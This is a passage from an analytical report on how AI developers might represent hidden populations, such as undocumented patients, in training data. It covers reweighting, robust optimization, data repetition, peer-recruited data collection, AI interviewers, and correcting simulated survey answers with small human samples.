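The analyst must know each cell's share of the population. The people on record in a cell must also resemble those who are not, an assumption that *Kpop* (2021) sets out formally. Both conditions are doubtful for hidden populations. The two estimates of the number of sex workers in Tororo, for example, would give weights that differ more than fivefold. The resemblance fails whenever data are missing not at random. Smaller cells contain people who are more alike, but *balance* notes that they may contain too few respondents to be useful.

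The equivalent in machine learning is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's error by its weight before the training program averages the errors.

### Ten documents that speak for 500 people

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, each by a different author. A hidden group makes up 5 percent of the population but wrote only 10 of the documents, or 0.1 percent. Each of those 10 documents gets a weight of 0.05/0.001, or 50, and each of the others gets 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95. The weighted shares match the population, but they use ten authors to represent the 500 group members whom a representative corpus of this size would include.

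Estimates from the corpus become less stable, because so much depends on ten documents. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (10 × 50² + 9,990 × 0.95²) ≈ 2,900

The developer has given up the precision of about 7,000 documents to represent the group. Estimates about the group itself do not improve, because they still rest on ten people, and percentages based on ten people have a margin of error of up to 31 points. Capping the weight at 10 would keep the effective sample size at about 9,250, but the group would count for 1 percent of the corpus instead of 5.

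If the group had written none of the documents, there would be no examples to reweight. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) notes that most surveys include a few "hardcore nonrespondents" whose chance of answering is effectively zero. Such people may make up the majority of a hidden population.

Weights also cannot correct for differences between members who write and members who do not. In the invented group used earlier, 60 percent of the writers trusted hospitals, compared with 22 percent of all members. If 70 percent of non-members trust hospitals, the true figure for the whole population is 67.6 percent. The unweighted corpus gives 70.0 percent and the weighted corpus 69.5, so a weight of 50 removes only about a fifth of the error. If 80 percent of the writers trusted hospitals and 22 percent of all members still did, weighting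 would increase the error.

Even correct weights may have little effect on a neural network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights matter early in training, but that their effect fades over repeated passes if the network can fit all its training examples. Once the network gets an example right, the weight has little error left to multiply. Penalising large parameter values restores some of the effect, but nobody knows how large a penalty would produce the intended weighting. Byrd and Lipton studied classifiers. A language model does not fit its whole corpus perfectly, though it could memorise ten documents that it sees 50 times.

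### Training for the worst-off group

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to reduce its worst-case error instead of its average error. In the version for known groups, the training program repeatedly checks which group has the highest error and gives that group more weight. Suppose one model makes errors on 10 percent of most people's documents and 40 percent of the hidden group's, while another makes errors on 12 and 25 percent. If the hidden group wrote 0.1 percent of the corpus, the average error rates are 10.03 and 12.01 percent, so ordinary training would favour the first model. Robust training would favour the second because its highest group error rate is 25 percent instead of 40.

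This version needs a group label for every training example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Work on language models often uses labels that don't identify who wrote the text. *RobustDebias* (2026) assigns a sentence to a group by the words it contains, so a sentence with religious terms belongs to the religion group. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups questions by difficulty. If a developer labelled text about undocumented immigrants by its vocabulary, robust training would give more weight to what police officers and journalists write about them.

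*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presents a version that needs no group labels. The developer only has to assume that every group makes up at least some minimum share, α, of the data. The method trains the model to do well on the worst reweighting of the data within a certain distance of the original. If that distance is large enough, one of the possible reweightings gives all the weight to the hidden group, so the group's error cannot exceed the worst-case error.

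The method ignores every example whose error is below a threshold and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the error exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 1, an error of 3 counts four times as much as an error of 2.

The guarantee weakens quickly as groups get smaller. The distance that Hashimoto and colleagues use is (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a group with 20 percent of the data and almost a million for one with 0.1 percent. At that distance, the method guards against high error on almost any small set of difficult examples, including garbled pages and spam. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that such outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and that one remedy is to discard a fraction of the examples with the highest error. In the corpus of 10,000, discarding the 1 percent of documents with the highest error could remove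 all ten of the group's documents.

If a group has no examples in the training data, every reweighting gives it a total weight of zero. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can control the error of a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the data.

Robust training can also overlook people who do appear in the data. Rosa, the woman with undiagnosed diabetes who avoided clinics, had a predicted risk of 2 percent and no diagnosis on file, so the model's error on her, measured by −log p, is only 0.02. Robust training gives more weight to large errors, so it would give her record little or none.

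Hashimoto and colleagues studied a different kind of absence, in which people stop using a service that works badly for them and the next model has even less of their data. They tested simple autocomplete programs trained on tweets, with 10 to 90 percent of the tweets labelled African-American English. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets and said whether they would keep using the program. In a simulation of user numbers based on these answers, robust training raised the median share of minority users who stayed from 70 to 85 percent. However, the workers only copied assigned tweets, and speakers of African-American English are underrepresented but not hidden. Better service might keep such users, but it would not reassure people who stay away because they fear arrest.

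### How much a group's own examples matter

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) compared reweighting with having more examples from a group. The five datasets included skin photographs of older and younger patients, census records of women and men, and reviews of history and fantasy books. None of the groups was a hidden population. The researchers kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent.

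Weighting and robust training helped most when a group's share was very small, but a better mix of examples helped more. Robust training, which the researchers tried only on images, reduced group errors more than weighting did. Weighting hardly affected the models trained on census records and worsened predictions from book reviews.

Rolf and colleagues described a group's error with the formula

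error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total number. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group, the second what it can learn from anybody, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The other letters are constants fitted to each group. For the older skin patients, p was 0.20 and the last two terms were close to zero, so doubling the number of their photographs would reduce the error by about 13 percent. The researchers fitted the formula only to groups with at least 50 to 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset, so it cannot predict what ten documents would achieve.

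The formula also implies that small groups should often make up a larger share of the data than of the population, even if the aim is to minimise the average error for the whole population. If groups differ only in size and p is 0.5, a group with 5 percent of the population should supply about 12 percent of the examples. In the corpus of 10,000, that would be about 1,200 documents instead of ten.

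A model can sometimes work well for a group without training examples from it. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied groups' shares in chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Their X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its final training included any. A skin model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without any from that source. The effect of leaving a group out depended on how separately the model represented the groups internally. Fluid around the lungs probably looks the same in an undocumented patient's X-ray as in anyone else's, so a model may not need that patient's data to detect it. But a model cannot learn how undocumented patients feel about hospitals from other people's records. Checking whether a model needs a group's data also requires some examples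 from that group for comparison.

### Repeating scarce text

Developers of language models usually weight whole domains instead of individual documents. *LinMix* (2026) sorts web pages into 576 domains, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and keeps the larger half, which covers 94 percent of the text. Pages are not sorted by author, so posts by undocumented patients might be scattered over several domains or fall into one that was left out.

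*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes DoReMi, a method that chooses domain weights by robust optimization. DoReMi prioritizes the domain where the model performs worst, but that domain may not contain any text by the people the model serves worst. The weights can also swing widely during training.

If a domain is small, giving it more weight means showing the model the same text repeatedly. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on abundant text mixed with scarce text, including German, Swahili and mathematics. They found that a model could use the scarce text up to 15 or 20 times before its error on new text of the same kind began to rise. For example, if 1.9 percent of 54 billion training tokens come from a source of 50 million tokens,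 the model sees that source about 20 times.

A weight of 50 is well beyond that range, and ten documents would probably tolerate even less repetition than the sources in the study. Sedova and colleagues found that larger sources tolerated more repetition, and their smallest source had 10 million tokens, while ten documents might have 10,000.

In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a lower best number of repetitions, about five for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. They found that source size made little difference. Their sources were much larger relative to the training budget, making up 2.5 to 10 percent of it before any repetition. Seven repetitions of the largest would displace most of the ordinary web text, which may explain part of the disagreement.

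Sedova and colleagues got better results by widening the definition of the scarce domain. In a test on high-quality web pages, a model trained on a broader selection from the top 10% had an error of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for one trained repeatedly on the top 1%. For a hidden group, the wider definition might include relatives, aid workers or people who have since gained legal status. This would add text but risk replacing members' accounts with outsiders'.

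Extra weight may still matter a great deal to a group whose share of the training mixture is just below a critical level. Li and colleagues cite *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) as evidence that a model may fail to learn facts from a domain until the domain's share passes such a level. A small trial may not show where that level is. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) found that predictions from small training runs fail when the full run repeats scarce text more often. At a weight of 1 percent, a trial on 100 million tokens uses a one-million-token source once, but a run on 10 billion tokens uses it 100 times.

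### People who are missing some of the time

Some statisticians use data on people who are occasionally missing to estimate what people who are always missing are like. The best-documented case is the US unemployment rate, which comes from the Current Population Survey. Its interviewers try to reach each household for four consecutive months, stop for eight, and then try for another four. If someone answers in March but not in April, their March answers provide some evidence about the people who did not answer in April.

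An article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking explains the reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose half of the people missing this month were unemployed last month and half had jobs. If 50 percent of unemployed people and 10 percent of employed people are unemployed a month later, the unemployment rate among the missing should be 30 percent.

Cai and Baker (2021), in *Masking Real Unemployment*, applied a more complex version to data from 2003 to 2019. They estimated unemployment at 14.5 percent among people missing from the survey, compared with 6.1 percent among those in it. Including the missing people raised the overall rate by 0.7 percentage points, to 6.8 percent.

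The adjustment was larger for Black workers because the survey covered only 72 percent of the Black population. Their observed unemployment rate was 10.9 percent, and the estimated rate among those missing was 20.7 percent. Weighting the two by coverage gives 0.72 × 10.9 + 0.28 × 20.7, or 13.6 percent. Cai and Baker made the calculation separately by month, age and sex and got 13.5 percent, 2.6 points above the observed rate.

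The researchers had earlier answers from only about a third of the people who did not respond. They assumed that the other nonrespondents were as likely to be unemployed as people of the same race, sex and age who had missed some interviews. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the estimates for nonrespondents are correct.

The estimate of 14.5 percent also depends heavily on the method. Applying the average month-to-month changes in Cai and Baker's paper to the people who dropped out gives an unemployment rate of only about 7 percent. Most of the adjustment therefore seems to come from their more complex procedure, which uses answers from several months at once.

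*How Does the Dramatic Rise of CPS Nonresponse Impact Labor Market Indicators?* (Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott, 2022) used a similar approach on the same survey and found that nonresponse had almost no effect on the unemployment rate. Among people in the labour force, 5.7 percent of those who missed the second interview had been unemployed a month earlier, compared with 5.3 percent of those who completed it. The survey did, however, underestimate how many people had jobs or were looking for them.

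Bernhardt and colleagues also tested whether people who miss a few interviews resemble those who miss many. About 60 percent of people in households that always responded had jobs. In households that missed one to seven of the eight interviews, the figure stayed between 65 and 67.5 percent. This similarity supports using occasional absentees as stand-ins for frequent ones. But the biggest change came between missing no interviews and missing one. There could be another between missing seven and missing all eight, but the survey has no employment figures for households that missed all eight.

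Most people who refuse this survey are not members of hidden populations. A hospital could try the same method with patients who came before an enforcement operation and stayed away afterwards. These patients would represent undocumented people who never come better than patients who kept coming would. But they once trusted the hospital enough to give it their names, so they may distrust it less than people who never come.

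### Guessing who belongs to the group

To give a hidden group more weight, an analyst has to know which records belong to its members, who have reason not to reveal their membership. Some researchers therefore infer it from other data.

In *Development and internal validation of three multivariable prediction models*, Rivers, Sun and colleagues (2023) predicted legal status from other survey answers for 473 Hispanic immigrants in Arizona, 85 of whom were undocumented. The three models were right for 64.3, 73.1 and 90.7 percent of people. Guessing that everyone was documented would have been right for 82 percent, so only the third model did better. Its published recall of 0.99 appears to describe the documented majority. The published figures are consistent only if this model missed about half of the undocumented people and wrongly classified about 1 percent of the documented people as undocumented.

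Those error rates would distort the weights. Among 100,000 patients, of whom 4,000 were undocumented, such a model would correctly flag about 2,000 people and wrongly flag about 960, so about a third of the records given extra weight would belong to patients who were not undocumented. The undocumented patients it flagged might also differ from those it missed.

*Comparing Imputation Approaches for Immigration Status in ED Visits* (Axeen, Gorman and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods of assigning immigration status, one based on logical rules and the other statistical, using 1.1 million emergency visits in Los Angeles County. The methods gave similar estimates of how often undocumented patients were admitted to hospital or had a behavioural health diagnosis. The researchers note that there is no verified way to identify status in these records, so the error rates are unknown. The methods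 could agree because both are right or because they make the same mistakes.

Rivers and colleagues argue that predicting immigration status could protect vulnerable people, because researchers would not have to ask them about it. But prediction also removes people's chance to refuse to answer. A researcher who predicted status for each Medicaid patient would create a field that Medicaid files lack, making it easier for immigration officers to search for undocumented people. More accurate predictions would improve the weights, but they would also make the file more useful to anyone who stole it or obtained it by court order. Prediction errors would put documented people at risk as well, by marking them as undocumented.

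Removing the predicted labels would not solve the problem if the weights remained. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) observes that weights look like any other column in a public data file. In the corpus of 10,000 documents, anyone who saw the weights could find the hidden group's ten authors by looking for a weight of 50. A developer could delete the weights after training, but would have to keep them secret until then and create them again to retrain the model.

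## Collecting data through peers and using a small sample

Reweighting can only make better use of the records a developer already has. The alternative is to ask members of a hidden group for new data, perhaps through respondent-driven sampling. Nobody appears to have published an AI dataset collected this way. Researchers have, however, used AI to manage recruitment for this kind of sampling. In *Reinforcement Learning for Respondent-Driven Sampling*, Weltz, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had a program choose each new participant's coupons based on how recruitment had gone so far. In simulations, this worked better than giving everyone the same coupons.

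### How peer recruitment could produce a dataset

Imagine that a developer wants a medical chatbot to give undocumented patients safe advice. A project could run like this:

1. The researchers and a few members of the group agree on what the data are for, who will hold them and when to delete them. The members may decide that the project should not go ahead.
2. The team picks seeds from circles that hardly overlap, such as farm workers, cleaners and students.
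3. Each participant consents aloud, receives a code number and says how many other members they know.
4. The participant does a paid task. To produce text, they describe something that happened to them. To produce ratings, they compare two of the chatbot's answers and choose the safer one. To produce test questions, they write a question they would really ask and explain what a dangerous answer would look like.
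5. The participant reads what the team plans to keep and strikes out anything they like.
6. They leave with three coupons and earn a bonus for each person who comes in with one.
7. People in later waves check the earlier contributions, for example by saying whether a question is realistic.

Test questions are the easiest of these to collect safely, because a question such as "Will the hospital ask to see my papers?" could come from any of thousands of people. Ratings also reveal little about the rater, but they are worth collecting only on subjects where belonging to the population affects the rating.

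The project could also run remotely. Visokay and colleagues list versions of respondent-driven sampling that recruit through websites, phone calls and WhatsApp. *Respondent-Driven Sampling in Online Social Networks* (Homan, Silenzio and Sell, 2013) presents a protocol for social media that sampled more accurately than the standard one in simulations. With remote recruitment, participants don't have to visit an office that the police might watch, but a coupon sent as a message leaves a record on both the sender's and the recipient's phones.

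It also makes it easier for impostors to join and submit stories written by a chatbot. These stories would add to the outsiders' picture of undocumented patients that the project is trying to replace. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) studied chatbot-written answers in ordinary paid surveys and tested countermeasures, such as asking people not to use a language model. A strict ban could exclude genuine members who need a model to translate their words or fix their spelling.

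### Why text is harder to collect than survey answers

A 500-word account of a clinic visit is unique, so it can identify its author more easily than a survey answer that many people share. Its spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases may match posts under the author's real name, and a nurse who was there may recognise the events. An editor could paraphrase the account to hide the style, but it would then no longer be in a member's own words. Coupon numbers increase the risk because they record who recruited whom, so anyone who recognised one author could try to guess who that author's friends are. The team should store the numbers apart from the text and delete them after calculating the weights.

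Speech is even riskier to collect because a voice can identify the speaker, as Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*. Even the gender label that most speech datasets include can reveal that someone is non-binary.

Small samples also produce little text. If 300 people, the number who took part in the Kampala survey, each wrote 1,000 words, they would produce about 400,000 tokens. The smallest scarce source that Sedova and colleagues tested in their study of repetition had 10 million. To match it, each participant would have to write about 25,000 words. Even repeated 20 times, the 400,000 tokens would make up less than a millionth of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Peer recruitment can therefore supply enough text for fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), but not enough to change pretraining much.

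Respondent-driven sampling also produces weights for people rather than for the words in a corpus. If Luz knows two other members and writes 200 words, while Omar knows ten and writes 2,000, the usual estimator counts Luz five times as heavily as Omar because she was less likely to receive a coupon. But Omar contributes ten times as many words, so the developer would have to count each of Luz's words 50 times as heavily as each of his to give both people their proper influence. A weight that large causes the repetition and memorisation problems described in the previous section. Asking everyone for the same number of short answers is simpler, because only the degree weights remain.

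### The nearest precedents

*WinoQueer*, the bias test built from a survey of 295 LGBTQ+ adults, is the best model for collecting test questions. Felkner and colleagues let respondents skip any question, published only short excerpts and kept the full answers confidential. They drew 182 distinct statements from those answers, then combined them with names, identities and sentence templates to make the 45,540 pairs. A small survey can yield a large test, although this one contains only 182 ideas. The researchers looked for the most common kinds of harm, so the test could have left out a harm that only a few community members knew about.

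Respondents volunteered after seeing a general call. Older, Black, Hispanic and Native American people were underrepresented. Peer recruitment might have reached more of them, and perhaps some people who would never answer a public call. The researchers' attempt to reduce bias with further training also worked much less well for some smaller groups, including non-binary and asexual people, than for LGBTQ+ people in general.

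The nearest precedent for ratings is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people on Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants filled in a profile, talked with some of 21 language models about subjects of their choice, and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, so participants' pay came to only about £16,000 in total.

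A code links each PRISM rating to the rater's age, ethnicity, religion, country of birth and other details, so developers can study what different people want from a model. *PRISM-X* (2026) used the data to personalise models. Kirk and colleagues found that identity was related to some of the subjects people raised, although every subject attracted a varied mix of people. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. The profile did not include legal status, so nobody can tell whether any of the 1,500 participants were undocumented.

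Copying those profiles would be dangerous for a hidden group and mostly unnecessary. If every participant in a peer-recruited project belongs to the group, their ratings show what members prefer without any personal details.

Communities that lack written text have run their own data projects for years. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) recommends supporting existing projects, such as Masakhane, and letting communities decide whether they want a language model at all. Sheppard and colleagues describe StammerTalk, a project in which AI researchers who stutter invited others online to record conversations and voice commands. Community members wanted the recordings made public, and some said that taking part had felt empowering. Most of these communities are underrepresented but do not avoid being recorded. Sheppard and colleagues warn that public recordings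 of queer speakers could help people target them, although some speakers might welcome being heard. They propose deciding in advance who may use the data and how contributors can withdraw, but they have not yet built a dataset this way.

*A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (2024) recruited people who were fluent in a local language and knew the local context, then asked them to supply positive, neutral and hateful text about a marginalised group. Such text can help a program recognise abuse, but the contributors were chosen for their local knowledge and did not have to belong to the group.

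*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) used four annotators, all of whom spoke African American Language. They rewrote texts from six sources into White Mainstream English, which gave 346 pairs. That was enough to show that six models had more trouble with African American Language, whose speakers are underrepresented but not hidden. One source was a set of Reddit discussions that admitted people of colour after they sent in a photograph of a forearm. A similar check on undocumented people would create a record of them, which is what they are trying to avoid.

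### Do people tell an AI interviewer more?

A participant who will not confide in a human interviewer might confide in a machine. The best evidence that privacy helps comes from a study that did not use AI. In *Disclosure of Violence against Women and Girls in Senegal*, Peterman, Dione and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 3,400 women and girls to either a face-to-face interview or a device that played the questions as audio and let them answer privately. The device raised reports of violence by a partner by 4 to 7 percentage points and reports of violence by others by 6 to 12 points. The Kampala researchers had used a similar device.

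An AI interviewer could combine this privacy with follow-up questions, and several recent studies are encouraging. *MimiTalk* (2025) found that people spoke more openly with an AI about academic misconduct, though the interviews had less emotional depth. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 interviewees felt more comfortable or willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI as with a person. The economist Xavier Jaravel told Fast Company Middle East that half of the people his team's AI interviewed would choose an AI again, while 15 percent would prefer a human.

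Verasight's *People are less comfortable raising sensitive topics with AI* points the other way. In its September 2025 survey of 1,519 US adults, 48 percent said they would be less comfortable raising such topics with an AI than with someone they knew, and 18 percent said they would be more comfortable. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Verasight did not ask people to compare an AI with an interviewer they had never met, and Jaravel's respondents had already agreed to talk to a machine.

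In *Technology-mediated screening interviews for youth mental health*, Mlakar, Šafran and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 106 young patients to an interview with a psychiatrist, a robot or a simple scripted chatbot. Patients who saw the psychiatrist were more satisfied, but all three groups were about equally willing to repeat their interview. The researchers hid from the robot and chatbot groups that a person was monitoring them from another room, and told them only afterwards. If a group that avoids being recorded discovered such a deception, recruitment would probably collapse.

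Most of these studies measured comfort, which does not show whether people revealed more. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) measured what people wrote. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview about asking for academic help, with either an AI or a person. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65 percent more text. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions, 22 in all. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of so many questions. The subject was not very sensitive, so the experiment cannot show whether people would admit more to an AI.

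Their AI was a small model running on the university's own computers, so no outside company received the transcripts. It malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded all four of that day's AI interviews. In a study that recruits through peers, such a failure could also reduce recruitment, since unhappy participants might not pass on their coupons.

None of these studies tested people who avoid being recorded, whose fear may be different. An AI interviewer removes the embarrassment of being judged by another person but not the fear of leaving a record, which it may increase because every answer is stored in a transcript. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* similarly argues that people may tell an AI more about their mental health while the stigma that silenced them remains. An AI interviewer may also influence what it measures. In an experiment described in Ohio State University's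 *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), people gave an AI richer political answers, but explaining their reasoning seemed to make their opinions slightly more extreme.

### Three uses for a hundred people

A developer who has recruited about 100 members can use their contributions in three ways:

| Use | What members provide | What the developer gains | What remains unsolved |
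|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Questions, or answers to compare with the model's | Evidence of large errors | The model still makes them |
| Fine-tuning it | Text, or examples of good answers | A model that answers differently | The change may not carry over to new questions |
| Correcting its simulated answers | Answers to a question the model has also answered | A better estimate for that question | The model itself is unchanged |

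Testing requires the fewest people. One person can show that a chatbot's advice would get someone deported, and the finding holds even if that person is not typical. Estimating how common a view is in the population takes more people, but a small sample can still expose a large error. If a model predicts that 72 percent of the participants trust hospitals and only 40 percent say they do, the error is 32 points. For 100 people chosen at random, the margin of error on the 40 percent is about 10 points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

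Fine-tuning is less predictable. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2026), Krsteski, Russo and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on US survey respondents' earlier answers and had them simulate the next round. In a diet survey that repeated an earlier question, the error of one model, Llama, fell from 214 to 9 percent of the true value. In an opinion survey that asked a new question, about the Supreme Court, Llama's error rose from 12 to 73 percent, and the other two models also got worse. Sample size may explain part of the difference, since the diet survey had 8,500 participants and the opinion survey fewer than 700, though both had more data than a team with 100 people would.

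To test the result, the team would also have to keep some participants out of the training data. In a peer-recruited sample, it should hold out whole recruitment chains. If one friend's answers are in the training set and another's are in the test set, the model can score well by learning the habits of their circle.

### Why simulated answers cannot check themselves

Having a model play 10,000 undocumented patients would be cheaper and safer than surveying real ones, but the answers would come from the same training text whose gaps the developer wants to fill. If that text leads the model to estimate that 70 percent of the group trust hospitals, the simulated patients will give about 70 percent, with a margin of error under one point. That margin shows only how precisely the developer has measured the model's estimate. Training the model on those answers would reinforce its existing predictions,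 and using them as a test would give it a high score for repeating those predictions.

Simulated people can also mislead developers about how members would behave. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared real and simulated participants in interviews led by AI. Real people who disliked revealing much seldom said so during the interview, and more often flagged the question or left a note afterwards. Simulated participants tended to object openly, with remarks such as "I don't really want to get into it", and the interviewer then moved on. A team that relied on simulations might conclude that its interviewer stops when people are uncomfortable, then use it to question frightened people who are too polite to object.

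### Correcting the simulation

A small number of human answers can break the circle. The developer has the model simulate an answer for everyone in the group, including the people in the sample, and measures how wrong it is about the sample:

corrected estimate = average simulated answer for the whole group + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the sample

In the hospital example, the model predicts that 70 percent of the whole group trust hospitals. For the 100 people in the sample, it predicts 72 percent, but 40 percent actually do. The corrected estimate for the whole group is 70 + (40 − 72), or 38 percent.

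The same sum can be written as 40 + (70 − 72). The human answers give 40 percent, and the simulation lowers this by 2 points because the sampled people have characteristics that the model associates with slightly more trust. If the model overestimates trust by the same amount in both predictions, the error cancels out. If it had predicted 90 and 92 percent, the corrected estimate would still be 38 percent.

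The correction therefore removes the model's overall bias, but the corrected estimate may not be more precise than one based on the human answers alone. If the simulated answers are no better than guesses about which individuals trust hospitals, the margin of error rises from about 10 points to 13. Even if they match individuals' answers as closely as the totals of 72 and 40 allow, the margin falls only to about 9.

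These margins assume that the 100 people are a simple random sample. In a peer-recruited sample with a design effect of 4, the effective sample size is only 25. The margin on the human answers doubles to about 19 points, and the margin on the corrected estimate becomes 18 to 26 points if the design effect is the same for the model's errors. At best, the true figure is probably between 20 and 56 percent. The team would have to recruit 400 people to match the precision of a random sample of 100. Even a design effect of 4 is optimistic, judging by Goel and Salganik's simulations.

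This loss of precision matters much less for testing the model than for estimating trust. A 32-point gap is still well outside a 19-point margin, so the developer can be confident that the model overstates trust without knowing precisely how many members trust hospitals.

### How well the correction worked

Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction on three questions from US surveys of the general public. The first asked what people had eaten in the past day, and the researchers converted the answers to calories. The second asked whether people lived better than their parents had at the same age, and the third asked how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. For each question, the researchers treated 100 people's answers as known and used them to correct simulated answers for everyone else.

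They simulated the answers in four ways. Two methods described each person to the model, one with demographic details alone and one with the person's past answers as well. The other two fine-tuned the model, one on past answers from the same survey and one on a separate collection of opinion polls. The table shows the average error across the three questions, as a percentage of the true value.

| How the answers were simulated | No correction | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
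|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 55.6 | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Description based on past answers | 50.8 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey | 34.7 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning on other polls | 86.2 | 19.1 | 3.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the uncorrected error as 24 to 86 percent, but the 24 percent comes from a baseline that used no language model. That baseline reused each person's answers from the previous day for diet and picked random answers for the other two questions. On average, all four kinds of simulation did worse than the baseline.

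The simple correction, which uses the formula above, removed most of the error but made the estimates less precise, because simulated answers that match individuals' answers poorly add noise. On average, its estimates using 100 people were only as precise as estimates from the answers of 57 to 68 people alone. The tuned correction multiplies every simulated answer by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the hospital example, it would give 40 − 2λ percent. The average λ was about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the tuned estimates relied almost entirely on the human answers.

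With tuning, the 100 people gave an effective sample size of between 101 and 114. The low errors in the last column therefore come mainly from the 100 people, whose average would have had no systematic bias even without a model. If the model simulates answers for a very large number of people, the effective sample size grows by a proportion of about 1/(1 − r²) − 1, where r is the correlation between simulated and human answers. A correlation of 0.35 increases it by 14 percent, and a correlation of 0.1 by 1 percent.

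The four models in the study were small and are far weaker than those of late 2026. Better models may predict individuals more accurately, but they can only use the information they are given about each person. Even among white women in their late sixties who had similar weights and no special diet, daily intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. The same answers cannot be used for both, because testing a model on people whose answers it was trained on overstates its accuracy.

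A correction for a whole population can make estimates for part of it worse. On the diet question, the error fell for six of the seven reported subgroups but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. A hidden group is a small part of any national survey, so a correction based on the general public could move the group's estimate in the wrong direction. The human answers used for the correction therefore need to come from the group itself.

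### Assumptions that a peer-recruited sample breaks

The study assumed simple random sampling, and Krsteski and colleagues note that real surveys would need proper weights. For a peer-recruited sample, the developer could replace the average gap with a weighted one:

Σ((hᵢ − sᵢ)/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dᵢ)

where hᵢ is a participant's answer, sᵢ is the simulated answer for that participant and dᵢ is their degree. These are the usual degree weights, and they depend on the usual assumptions. The developer would also need a margin of error that allows for recruitment chains, such as one from the tree bootstrap.

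The missing sampling frame is harder to replace. Simulating answers for the whole group requires the age, sex and other characteristics of a large number of its members, and no such list exists for a hidden population. The developer could use the profiles of the 100 participants instead, but then the simulated average would be 72 percent for both the whole group and the sample. The corrected estimate would be 72 + (40 − 72) = 40 percent, the same as the human figure.

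A larger peer-recruited sample could supply the profiles. For example, 1,000 people might give their age and years in the country, and 100 of them might also answer the main question. But since the gain is 1 to 14 percent, it would make more sense to ask more people the main question.

The method also relies on participants answering truthfully. Krsteski and colleagues used surveys about food, living standards and judges, which few people have reason to lie about. But an undocumented patient may say she trusts hospitals because she suspects the interviewer works with one. The correction would then move the estimate towards what participants were willing to say.

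Finally, the people who answer must resemble those who do not. Correcting a model with answers from a peer-recruited sample would improve its estimate for the people coupons can reach. If those the coupons miss are more afraid of hospitals, the estimate for the whole group would still be too high.

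## Whether the gap should be filled

A developer who could recruit members of a hidden group would still have to decide whether to ask them for data. The argument for asking has four premises:

1. Models affect people in hidden groups.
2. Missing data makes those models work worse for them.
3. More data would make the models work better for them.
4. The benefit would exceed the risk.

All four have to hold for the particular model that a developer plans to build, and some are much safer than others.

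### Would more data help these people?

A model can affect people who never use it. A hospital may use one to decide which patients to call back, and a woman who would never type her symptoms into a chatbot may have a daughter who does it for her. The first premise therefore holds even though people who avoid clinics because clinics keep files may also avoid chatbots, which store conversations. It is weakest for chatbots that nobody consults on the group's behalf, because improving those would do little for people who avoid them.

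Whether the second premise holds depends on the task. Alloula and colleagues' X-ray model did not need data from older patients in its final training, and some of a language model's errors could come from prejudice among the people who wrote its training text. The premise is strongest when the answer depends on the fear that keeps people out of the records. For example, clinic records cannot show how many people who avoid clinics have untreated diabetes.

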